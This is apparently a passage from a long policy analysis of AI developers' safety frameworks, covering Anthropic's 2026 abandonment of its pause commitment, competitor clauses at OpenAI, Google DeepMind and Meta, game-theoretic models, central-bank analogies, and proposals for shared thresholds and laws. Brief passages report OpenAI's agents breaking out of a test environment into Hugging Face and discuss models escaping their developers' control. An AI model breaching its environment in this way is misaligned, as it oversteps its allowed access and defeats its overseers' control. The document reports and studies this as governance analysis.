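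If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly on the ground that other developers create much of the risk anyway, it must compare its safeguards with theirs, report what it has done to encourage regulation, and get the approval of both the board and the trust. This gives the trust a veto it lacked before. But the board could remove the veto without the trust's consent, because it still only has to consult the trust about changes to the policy.

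Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The table lists its three commitments about competitors. A "highly capable" model is one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic must have established | What it will do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
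| Competitors have strong safety measures | There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| One competitor has a better safeguard | There is strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

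In the most likely situation, which falls between the top two rows, several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. Anthropic has not promised to delay in that case. GovAI adds that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to carry out the plans it has promised to follow regardless of what its rivals do.

### Changes since February 2026

On 2 April, version 3.1 clarified that a doubling of AI progress meant a doubling in what models can do, rather than in researchers' productivity. It also stated that Anthropic could still pause when the policy did not require it. Version 3.2, of 29 April, let the trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and veto the choice of reviewers. Version 3.3, of 26 May, rewrote the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons.

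Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, keeps the commitment to delay when Anthropic is in the lead. In other cases, the company says it "would strongly consider pausing". A model now counts as highly capable if Anthropic's models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects a doubling of the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due to automated research.

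Anthropic's declaration in November that it had met this threshold probably satisfies the first half of the condition about being in the lead, because the declaration covers models that the company "will imminently develop". Some doubt remains because, as Zinner notes, Anthropic had said a day earlier that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The second half almost certainly fails, because the leading American companies are too close together for Anthropic to be sure that no competitor would soon catch up, so the delay it announced in November was voluntary. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, the company was also considering another update to the policy, to preserve human control over its models' development.

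So far, Anthropic has largely done what it said it would under the new system. By April it had launched the ambitious security research projects on its roadmap. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October it finished an automated system for finding weaknesses in its biological weapons safeguards, ahead of a January 2027 deadline. The August *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes to the policy since the previous report. These steps took work, but they required much less sacrifice than a pause would.

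### The case for the change

In version 3.0, Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem, since catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. If a careful company paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for.

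Anthropic explained in its announcement that it had expected its thresholds to produce evidence that would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the evidence was ambiguous. By 2026 its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but passing did not show that they were dangerous. It supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still unclear. More powerful models are also available before such trials end.

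The US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and Anthropic doubted that any company could meet the highest security standards alone. The research institute RAND described its own top standard as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels so loosely that it would certainly meet them, but thought that would defeat their purpose.

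Karnofsky's more general defence is that companies should achieve as much safety as possible for a given amount of commercial harm. He argues that a strict promise made before the circumstances are known can force a company into an expensive measure with little benefit, and so provoke a backlash against the whole policy. He thinks the best goals are ambitious but achievable, like the protections against weapons advice that Anthropic built for ASL-3. He also says such policies were meant to push companies to prepare, try out ideas for regulators and spread understanding of the risks, and that a long voluntary pause was never a main aim.

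Karnofsky has an interest in the outcome, since he works for Anthropic and is married to its president. But he concedes, against his own case, that it would not obviously have been wrong for Anthropic to draft the new policy and keep it in reserve until the old one forced the company to invoke the escape clause. He preferred to act early because employees needed to know whether to work on achievable safeguards or on the much harder ones the old policy implied. He also thought a company facing an automatic pause would struggle to write honest risk reports.

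GovAI was rather negative at first but ends up mostly agreeing. It considers three options: pausing when the old policy required it, keeping the promise and using the escape clause, or dropping the promise and explaining why. It prefers the third because the escape clause would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. This only partly supports version 3.0, which lets Anthropic make the same argument in a Risk Report, though with the approval of the board and the trust. GovAI also thinks Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing or spending on its roadmap goals.

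### The case against it

Two critics, Mowshowitz and Habryka, argue that a company that breaks a promise should answer for it, even if the promise was a mistake. Mowshowitz writes that essentially nobody thinks Anthropic should pause merely because it once said it would. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change openly instead of quietly rewriting the policy just before a launch.

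Their evidence that the promise was firm includes statements by employees. On LessWrong, someone complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would actually pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were very clear, quoted the sentence in bold and called such complaints "exceedingly lazy takes". After the change, he said he had meant only that the policy drew clear lines, not that the company would never move them. His original words allow that reading, but the complaint was about what Anthropic would do, and a reader would naturally have taken his reply as an answer to it.

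Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who thinks version 3.0 is an improvement, wrote that much of the 2023 text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they turned out to be. He called this poor judgement and included himself in the criticism. He added that the early policies contained huge ambiguities and that no secret internal version defined "commitment" more precisely.

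Thomas says staff could read discussions of something like version 3.0 as early as January 2025. Anthropic published versions 2.1 and 2.2 in the following months with the promise still in the opening sentence. By his account, then, job applicants could read a public commitment for about a year while employees discussed replacing it. Those discussions don't show that Anthropic had decided to replace it, and Mowshowitz says he has confirmation that the board approved the new version only shortly before its release. But Anthropic could still have told outsiders that the commitment was under review.

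Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk, argued that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to recruit people worried about safety, to dismiss critics, and to make the case for voluntary measures when governments were more willing to regulate. Thomas agreed that the policy had helped somewhat with recruitment, but thought the impression that Anthropic would not push the AI frontier had mattered more. He disputed the point about regulation, saying the policy was meant to make such rules easier to pass into law.

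### Amendment, escape clause or breach

Anthropic made the change by amendment. It rewrote the text, the board approved it, and the company published the new version and a record of the changes.

Anthropic did not use the escape clause, which applied only if a rival had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic did not claim that this had happened. Using the clause would also have kept the promise in force for the future, along with the duty to admit the danger and press for regulation.

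Whether Anthropic broke its promise depends on what counts as the promise. Anthropic considered itself compliant with the written policy in February 2026. Its ASL-3 protections were running, and on 10 February it concluded that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the next threshold for automating AI research, which was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic admitted that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which covered much of what reaching the threshold would have required. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold and kept only a higher one.

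If the promise included what employees told people about it, the critics have a good case that Anthropic broke it. But such a breach is hard to establish because employees said different things. Thomas, for example, says he had been fairly open about thinking a unilateral pause was unlikely.

The higher threshold was close to the one that Anthropic declared met in November. Under the old policy, it would probably have required the security standard that Karnofsky thought unachievable without something close to a pause. If the board had left the policy alone, Anthropic might have had to pause less than nine months later. A critic can say that the company dropped its promise shortly before it would have mattered. Karnofsky could answer that a company facing an automatic pause might never have made the declaration. Anthropic had also revised the definition of the threshold in the meantime, so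 nobody can be sure what the old policy would have required.

### Why Anthropic dropped the plan

Fear of rivals has the most direct support of the five reasons for dropping a plan, because Anthropic gives it in the policy itself. But Anthropic already knew about this problem in 2024, when it wrote an exception for competitors.

Some of the information was new. Anthropic had not expected its tests to be so inconclusive, and Karnofsky had hoped for more political support. Inconclusive tests are a good reason to rewrite thresholds but a weaker reason to drop the pause. When Anthropic faced the same uncertainty in May 2025, it applied the stronger protections.

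Time inconsistency fits the events. By 2026 Anthropic had already gained much of what the promise could bring, including recruits, similar frameworks at rival companies and laws requiring them, while the expensive safety levels were still ahead. But a company worried only about its rivals would have behaved the same way, so this evidence cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

There is little sign that Anthropic's aims changed. Karnofsky was not at the company when it made the promise, and critics such as Habryka accept that Karnofsky's view of it had been consistent. The evidence also does not show that the promise was insincere. Some staff told Habryka that they were ready to pause if they could not protect the model weights from state-backed hackers.

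### Would those who relied on the promise have accepted the change?

The strongest case that readers of Anthropic's 2024 policy would have accepted the later change starts with the policy's text. Anyone who had read all of it knew that the board could amend it and that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if rivals did not match them. When Anthropic changed the policy, it kept every protection already in place and committed to publishing its reasons for going ahead. If these readers had known in advance that in 2026 rivals would be close, there would be little regulation and a security standard would be out of reach, many might have preferred open reporting to a promise to pause that the company would probably not keep.

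The strongest argument that people who relied on Anthropic's pause commitment would not have accepted the change in advance is that a unilateral promise matters most when rivals press ahead and governments do nothing. If every company were willing to stop, or the law required it, few people would need Anthropic's promise. The new policy also reversed the default when the facts are uncertain. Under the 2024 text, Anthropic had to keep its safeguards unless it could point to a dangerous rival. Under version 3.0, it can go ahead unless it has clear evidence that no rival is close, or that all of them are safe. Habryka thinks Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy, but he also thinks it should never have published that policy, so his view does not count as acceptance in advance. Somebody who took a job because of the pause commitment might well have declined it if they had known the commitment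 would be dropped.

On present evidence, the second case is stronger for people who joined or supported Anthropic because of the pause, especially those who did so under the 2023 text, which had no exception for ordinary rivals. The first case is more convincing for outsiders who had read the 2024 footnote and mainly wanted to know how dangerous the models were.

Better evidence exists, but most of it is private. Karnofsky says he has seen surprisingly few specifics about who promised what to whom, and who made plans on that basis. Recruiting emails and investor presentations from 2023 to 2025 could supply those specifics. So could a survey asking employees hired in those years what they had heard about the pause and whether they would have joined without it. Board records would show when Anthropic's leaders concluded that they would not pause alone, and what advice the trust gave. If the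 leaders reached that conclusion before publishing version 2.1 or 2.2, the opening sentence of those documents would be very hard to defend.

Karnofsky also has a private document describing the circumstances in which he thinks Anthropic should pause on its own, and says he may publish a version of it. If he does, outsiders could compare its conditions with those Anthropic removed.

In April 2026, Mowshowitz promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost to itself. That autumn, the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic, partly over version 3.0, and Amodei answered with a list of costly choices the company had made, including strict biological safeguards and the delayed release of its Mythos model. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz's account of the exchange, accepts that these choices came at substantial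 cost. They show that Anthropic's leaders will sometimes give up revenue for safety when they judge it right, but not that they would do so because a published rule required it.

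## Clauses that depend on what rivals do

Anthropic's main reason for ending its pause commitment was its rivals' conduct. Other developers have written this reason into their safety frameworks in advance as a competitor clause, an escape clause triggered by what rival developers do. New Zealand's central bank could also excuse a missed target by pointing to outside events, but having an exception for earthquakes does not affect whether one happens. A competitor clause may change how rivals act, and they may have such clauses of their own.

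### The clauses compared

OpenAI's clause is the most detailed. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which announced the April 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that it may adjust its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It would first have to "rigorously confirm" that the risk has changed and conclude that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

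OpenAI judges for itself whether the facts satisfy these conditions. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. If a model reaches a "Critical" threshold, OpenAI must halt its development until the company has specified safeguards that would be adequate, and a loosened requirement might shorten that halt. Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) analysed which actions the framework demands and which it only encourages or allows, and reached the conclusion in their title, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. Loosening requirements under the competitor clause is another action that the framework allows.

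OpenAI still applied the 2025 framework to Astra in September 2026, but it was already rewriting the document, so the clause may change.

Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that some protections do little good unless the whole industry adopts them, and that its own adoption may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. The company did not say what event would release it from its commitments or what minimum protections it would keep.

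Meta's 2025 framework puts the comparison with rivals into the threshold itself, because its most serious rating depends on whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe. Once a rival offers a model with the same ability, Meta's model is no longer unique, and Meta could relax its safeguards without invoking any exception. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons avoids this problem by comparing a model's help with the tools available in 2021. A rival's release cannot change that baseline, so OpenAI would have to invoke its clause on rivals openly to relax its safeguards.

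The table sets these clauses beside Anthropic's, which the previous section described.

| | Trigger | Who decides | What the developer must disclose | Least protection kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, since April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI's management, with a board committee overseeing | That it is making an adjustment | More than the rival's |
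| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | A rival passes a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent measures | Anthropic | The overall risk from AI, including its own models | None stated |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Other developers create much of the risk anyway | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | A comparison of its safeguards with its rivals' | The protections it plans whatever rivals do |
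| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Other organisations do not adopt similar protections | Google | Nothing specific | None stated |

OpenAI's trigger is the easiest for outsiders to check, because releases are public. Anthropic's 2024 clause could apply based on a forecast, before the rival had done anything. No developer appears to have used any of these clauses to loosen a safeguard, so nobody knows how strictly the companies would interpret them.

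### Two developers and one decision

A simple game shows how a competitor clause can affect the rival conduct that triggers it. Developers A and B each have a model past a dangerous threshold. Without knowing the other's choice, each must either hold, meaning keep its promise to pause, or proceed. The table gives A's payoffs in two versions of the game, and B's payoffs mirror them.

| | B holds | B proceeds |
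|---|---|---|
| A holds | 3 | 0 |
| A proceeds, first version | 2 | 1 |
| A proceeds, second version | 4 | 1 |

In the first version, both companies fear an accident enough that they would rather both hold than win the race. But a company that holds alone gets nothing, because it loses its customers and the danger remains. If A thinks B will hold with probability p, A's expected payoff is 3p from holding and 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p from proceeding. A therefore holds when 3p ≥ 1 + p, or p ≥ 1/2.

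Now suppose each company has promised to hold, and breaking the promise would lower its payoff by 0.6, for example through resignations. A's expected payoff from proceeding is then 0.4 + p, so A holds if it sees at least a 20 percent chance that B will. A competitor clause removes the penalty only when B proceeds. This raises the expected payoff from proceeding to 1.4p + (1 − p), or 1 + 0.4p, so A holds only if it sees at least about a 38 percent chance that B will. If A sees a 30 percent chance, the clause leads it to proceed when it would otherwise have held.

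With the clause, both companies can proceed, each because it expects the other to, however large the penalty for departure. Without the clause, a penalty above 1 makes holding better for A whatever B does. With it, A faces no penalty when B proceeds, so A gets 1 by proceeding and 0 by holding.

B can also read A's clause, which may change what B expects A to do. Suppose each company has made no costly promise and thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the other will hold back. If new clauses lower both estimates to 45 percent, both companies proceed, and each can say that the other's conduct proved it right. In Obstfeld's model, expecting a devaluation brings one about in much the same way.

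A promise with a clause can still be better than no promise. Without a promise, A needs a 50 percent chance that B will hold in order to hold too, compared with 38 percent under a promise with a clause. If A would never sign a promise that bound it regardless of what its rivals did, the clause makes a joint pause somewhat more likely.

In the second version, winning the race is worth more than a joint pause. If B holds, A gets 4 by proceeding and 3 by holding. If B proceeds, A gets 1 by proceeding and 0 by holding. A gains 1 by proceeding in either case, so trusting B more will not lead A to hold. If the companies choose only once, they will hold only if an outside party imposes a penalty above 1 for proceeding.

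A competitor clause weakens that penalty too. Suppose the penalty is 2 but the clause waives it whenever the rival proceeds. The payoff is then 2 for proceeding alone and still 1 for proceeding together, as in the first version. Both companies could then hold, but only if each thought the other was at least 50% likely to hold. A regulator who wants to be sure of a pause would have to fine both companies if both proceeded, even if one was only responding to the other.

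It is hard to tell which version describes the AI industry. Executives who call for a joint slowdown may have the first version's payoffs. But companies in the second version also prefer payoffs of 3 each to 1 each, so they too would call for a common rule, and would keep racing without one.

### The case for a competitor clause

The best defence of these clauses is that a careful developer that stops alone may give up a great deal without making people much safer. Criminals who want help with a weapon will use whichever model gives it most readily. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival's poorly protected model creates a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year, and that a careful developer's well-protected model raises this to 1.05 percent. If the careful developer stopped, the annual risk would fall by only 0.05 percentage points. This is called a marginal-risk argument because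 it counts only the danger that one developer adds to the existing level.

The careful developer may also reduce the danger that others create. It publishes safety techniques that rivals can copy, and it can show lawmakers that a protection is affordable. If its example led the rival to improve its safeguards and lower the chance from 1 percent to 0.9, the world would be safer with both models, at 0.95 percent, than with only the rival's at 1 percent. Amodei similarly argues that a company can do more to pull others towards better practices if it is in the lead.

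Careful developers may also be needed for defence. In a September 2026 passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called this the strongest argument he sees for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. He had in mind AI that could secure infrastructure and stop rogue AI agents as they act, but he added that the need for defence must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

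### Why the argument is easy to misuse

A developer that uses a competitor clause makes a claim about a rival's safeguards. Anyone can check part of this claim by trying to get dangerous advice out of the rival's public model. Outsiders cannot see how well the rival guards its model's weights or monitors models it uses only internally. Competing developers may know little more. OpenAI paused its most capable models in September 2026 without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom. A company in that position could hardly "rigorously confirm" that a rival's protections are weaker, as OpenAI's own clause requires.

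Several developers can also each cite the others' models as a reason to keep selling their own. Suppose two companies sell models that would help a criminal equally well. The chance of a catastrophe is 1 percent if either or both models are on sale, and 0.1 percent if neither is. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its model alone would not reduce the risk, although withdrawing both would reduce it by 90 percent. The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed cases like this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), arguing that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if the act makes no difference by itself.

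OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, and would if both sides measured safeguards the same way. But companies tend to think well of their own work. Suppose companies A and B both have OpenAI's clause, both start with safeguards worth 10 on some scale, and each underrates the other's by 2 points. A sees B's safeguards as an 8 and lowers its own to 9. B sees A's 9 as a 7 and lowers its own to 8. After six such steps, A is at 5 and B at 4, and each has believed throughout that it was the more careful company. OpenAI also requires that an adjustment not meaningfully increase the overall risk, which should stop this, but each step is small enough to look harmless.

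The marginal-risk argument also covers only some dangers. It works best for misuse, where one model can substitute for another. But if each company's models might escape its control, every additional company that proceeds adds its own risk, and there is little reason for a competitor clause to cover that risk. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, carelessness by a rival would not have made the break-in any less harmful.

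The claim about influence has weaknesses too. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the whole field, so a leader that pauses may slow its rivals as well as lose ground to them. He adds that a company that is behind can still draw others towards good practices, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz argues that the strategy is not worthwhile for anyone who, like him, considers Anthropic's own standards woefully inadequate. In that case, Anthropic encourages rivals to race and gets them to adopt protections that are still too weak.

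### Holding unless others proceed, and holding if others hold

A conditional promise to hold if others hold would require the same conduct as a competitor clause if all developers could see what the others were doing. When the evidence is unclear, a developer with a competitor clause has to hold until it can show that a rival has gone ahead, while a developer with a conditional promise may proceed until it can show that its rivals are holding. Anthropic moved from a competitor clause to a conditional promise for most situations in February 2026.

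A conditional promise has the clear advantage of giving rivals a reason to hold. In the second version of the game, suppose B must choose first, and A promises to do whatever B does. B gets 3 by holding and 1 by proceeding, so it holds, although it would have proceeded if neither had known the other's choice.

But this promise is time-inconsistent, because once B has held, A gets 4 by proceeding and 3 by keeping its word. If the two companies face the same choice repeatedly, B can retaliate. A would gain 1 now by breaking its word, then lose 2 in every later round because both would proceed from then on. A does better to keep its promise if it gives the next round at least a third of the weight it gives this one. This condition is easy to meet unless A expects this round to settle the race.

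Conditional promises can also leave everyone waiting for someone else to start. Treaties solve this by taking effect only when enough countries have joined. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, for example, required 55 countries, including industrial ones that emitted 55 percent of industrial countries' carbon dioxide in 1990. AI developers could likewise promise to hold, with the promise binding only once every company with a model near the threshold has signed. In its sentence about other organisations, Google DeepMind warns that it may not adopt protections if others don't, but it doesn't promise to adopt them if others do.

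### Attempts at a common rule

In September 2026, executives at Anthropic and OpenAI began calling for rules that would apply to everyone. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, democratic governments and the industry would together govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own and has since begun working with evaluators, but the other two steps require cooperation from others.

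In the same month, OpenAI called for international standards, partly to solve "collective action problems", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Pachocki argued that AI labs could not deal with the risks alone and that governments and companies needed common safety standards, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI scientist warns AI could outpace human control calls for slowdowns*.

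In a 22 November essay, Pachocki went further and asked developers to agree on shared measures of AI progress and on how much their monitoring of models must improve before they cross each threshold. One list of thresholds would replace the companies' separate clauses. A company could then no longer cite a rival's weaker standard, but it could still cite a rival that ignored the shared one.

InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describes a five-part outline for a law that Amodei published on 30 November. Developers would have to assess the risks of training models and using them internally, as well as the risks of releasing them. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would run compulsory tests, and evaluators would work inside the companies. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve later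 ones. The law could also block the training or use of a model if its capabilities had passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

The last part is a threshold commitment that no company could amend by itself. Amodei wants a law because, he argues, a single company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk. A competitor clause makes this worse, since one company's retreat can release all the others from theirs. The proposed compulsory wait is four to six times as long as the 14 days that Anthropic is trying on its own, but if every American developer has to wait, none loses ground to another.

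The law would not cover Chinese developers. Amodei proposes blocking exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China and cutting off remote access to data centres, so that American companies have enough of a lead to be careful. President Trump has argued that the risk of China catching up justifies lighter rules. A national law could therefore come to include its own competitor clause, with China as the rival.

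OpenAI published its proposal a few hours after Amodei's. The company wants limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and wants developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each threshold. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. According to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, OpenAI considers shared standards essential so that those who are more cautious do not suffer "a competitive disadvantage".

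OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Lower scores are better, and a model that always gives the correct next piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI calls perplexity the closest thing it has to an IQ for models. The company published its own scores over time, although they are commercially sensitive.

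A single number is attractive because developers could agree on it in advance. But Pachocki himself acknowledges, according to InfoCom, that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while making its models far more capable. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published scores, because the scores come from the company's internal code. An independent tester could solve this problem by using a secret set of texts, but the scores would still miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

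OpenAI would focus the first threshold on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, which is closer to the danger but harder to quantify. The company accepts that interpreting any such standard will require some judgement. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

| Proposal | Number | Measure | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September | None | None | Evaluators inside companies; governments and industry would govern the pace |
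| Pachocki, 22 November | For developers to agree | Shared measures of progress and of monitoring, still to be chosen | The developers themselves |
| Amodei, 30 November | A wait of 60 to 90 days; capability limits still to be set | Compulsory tests, still to be designed | Government agencies and licensed testers, under a law |
| OpenAI, 30 November | None | Perplexity with other tests; ability to monitor at the first threshold | Left open |

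Amodei's November outline is the only one of the four that includes a figure, and it goes furthest on enforcement. Critics still think it is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban "AI too powerful for humans to control". A ban would remove the question of how long to wait, but somebody would still have to decide which models are too powerful.

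Developers could also agree on limits among themselves, as Pachocki suggests, but an agreement between competitors to hold back their products may break American competition law. A statute would remove that risk and could provide the outside penalty that the second version of the game requires.

Until there is such a law, OpenAI's own position remains ambiguous. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and Anews reports that they asked other leading developers to make the same commitment. Their own commitment did not depend on whether the others agreed. But the 2025 framework lets OpenAI relax its requirements when a rival releases a dangerous model, and an engineer at the company could not tell which text would prevail.

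## Outside checks and penalties

If OpenAI ever used its competitor clause, outsiders would see its conclusion about the rival but very little of the evidence. They are in the same position when a developer reports that a new model falls just short of a threshold. Central banks also have information that the public cannot check, and economists have worked out how much this limits a rule with exceptions.

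### Telling a response from an excuse

*Monetary Policy Games and the Role of Private Information* (Canzoneri 1984, final version 1985) considers a central bank that privately forecasts how much money people will want to hold. When demand is about to rise, the bank should supply more money to keep prices steady. But its forecasts are often wrong, so prices sometimes rise even though the bank acted in good faith. People see the inflation but not the forecast, so they cannot tell an honest mistake from a deliberate attempt to surprise them.

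The inflation model has the same problem if only the bank sees the shock. Under the ideal rule, a bank with λ = 0.5 responds to a two-point shock with 1 percent inflation. A bank that gives in to a standing temptation of k = 0.75 chooses 1 percent after a shock of only 1.25 points. It can claim that the shock was two points, and nobody else can disprove it.

One remedy is for people to stop trusting the bank for a time whenever inflation passes a fixed line, whatever explanation the bank gives. Suppose the line is 1 percent and shocks follow the distribution that Obstfeld used. A bank that always gives in to the temptation crosses the line in about 17 percent of years, and an honest bank crosses it in about 6 percent. With the line at 0.5 percent, those figures would rise to 42 and 22 percent. People sometimes have to punish an honest bank for bad luck, because a bank whose explanations they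 always accepted would have no reason to be honest.

Staff and campaigners could treat AI developers the same way, withdrawing their trust from any company that launches a model close to a threshold. They would sometimes punish a company whose model was safe, and they would learn slowly. The tempted bank takes about six years on average to cross the 1 percent line, and a developer may reach a given threshold only once.

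### A ceiling that needs no explanation

Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, asked what rule a society should write for a central bank when only the bank can see the economic shock. A rule that allows 1 percent inflation after a two-point shock is useless, because the bank will report whatever shock permits the inflation it wants. In effect, society can only decide which inflation rates to allow, and the bank will pick its favourite among them. Since the bank is always tempted towards too much inflation, forbidding low rates would do no good, so the rule should be a ceiling on inflation.

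Under fairly general assumptions about the shocks, Athey and colleagues find that society can do no better than legislate a cap on inflation, even with a more elaborate scheme such as giving a central bank that inflates a lot this year less freedom next year. The stronger the temptation to inflate, the lower the cap should be. If the temptation is strong enough, the bank should have no discretion at all.

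The table shows this for the two banks from the section on rules and discretion, using Obstfeld's shocks, which have the same variance of 1.5.

| | k = 0.75, λ = 0.5 | k = 1.5, λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Best cap on inflation | 0.5 percent | 0.25 percent |
| Share of years in which the bank wants more than the cap allows | 50% | 85% |
| Average loss, best cap | 1.63 | 3.54 |
| Average loss, fixed rule at zero | 2.06 | 3.75 |
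| Average loss, discretion | 1.88 | 9.38 |
| Average loss, ideal rule | 1.31 | 2.63 |

The cap also does slightly better than Obstfeld's escape clause, which gave average losses of about 1.75 and 3.56. Nobody can expect inflation above the cap, so expected inflation cannot keep rising as it could under his clause. But someone has to enforce a cap, and Obstfeld wanted an arrangement that would work when policymakers decide for themselves. In this example, the best cap leaves the bank no freedom once k reaches 3 points, the size of the largest shock, because the bank would then want to inflate whatever the shock.

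A cap would let an AI developer depart from its promise up to a fixed limit without having to prove anything. In the hospital case, the developer might be allowed to keep a model past the threshold running for up to fifty customers and thirty days, for any reason, with no exceptions beyond that. Outsiders would not have to judge whether the emergency was real. The limit would be too tight in some real emergencies, so the cap's average loss is higher than the ideal rule's.

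The comparison with an inflation cap is weaker when outsiders can observe neither the developer's conduct nor its reasons. Anyone can see when inflation exceeds a cap, but nobody outside a developer can count how many of its staff use an unreleased model or see how well it protects the model's weights, so a rule on either would need an inspector.

### Who would notice, care and punish

Even a visible breach does no harm to a developer if nobody responds to it. In 1994 the political scientist James Fearon used the term "audience costs" for what leaders lose at home when they make a public threat and back down. Lohmann, who had earlier proposed letting governments overrule their central bankers, applied the idea to institutions in *Why Do Institutions Matter?* (2003). She argued that an independent central bank or a constitution is binding only if some audience notices a departure, cares about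 it and can punish whoever is responsible.

Even when an audience exists, it can be too weak to enforce a commitment. Martin (2017), in *International institutions*, argues that international bodies are weak commitment devices because they can impose only limited penalties on members that break their promises.

Staff are best placed to notice a broken promise. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control very capable AI. People familiar with the team later told reporters that it never received that share. Both of its leaders left in May 2024, and one of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI lost respected researchers to rivals, but it disbanded the team and kept growing. Because the promise concerned resources, the case does not show how staff would respond to a broken threshold commitment.

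Customers probably impose the weakest penalties, since they rarely see how a developer tests its models, and there is no well-known case of a large customer leaving over a threshold promise. Investors have shown little concern either, judging by Anthropic's share sale. But now that Anthropic has listed its shares, investors can sue over misleading statements in its filings, including false accounts of its safety practices.

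Regulators have responded mainly to accidents. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states told OpenAI in a letter that it had failed to confirm that its "secure and isolated" test environment was secure. The letter imposed no penalty, but it may have added to the pressure on the company. Later that month, OpenAI called for California's AI law to go further, although it had lobbied against that law a year earlier. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) saw a possible second motive, since stricter rules could also hold back OpenAI's competitors.

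Courts can act under ordinary consumer law. On 1 June 2026, Florida's Attorney General sued OpenAI and its chief executive under the state's general law against deceptive trade practices. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the state claims that the company launched ChatGPT using deceptive practices and disregarded safety warnings. If the case succeeds, other states could argue that a published safety promise is also a statement to consumers. For now, it shows only that a developer may have to defend such statements in court.

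### What the laws require

Three American states have passed laws that give safety frameworks some legal force. The table sets them beside the European Union's rules.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | European Union, AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | The same, and register with a state office | The same, with a yearly outside audit | Assess and reduce serious risks; companies that sign the Code also write a framework |
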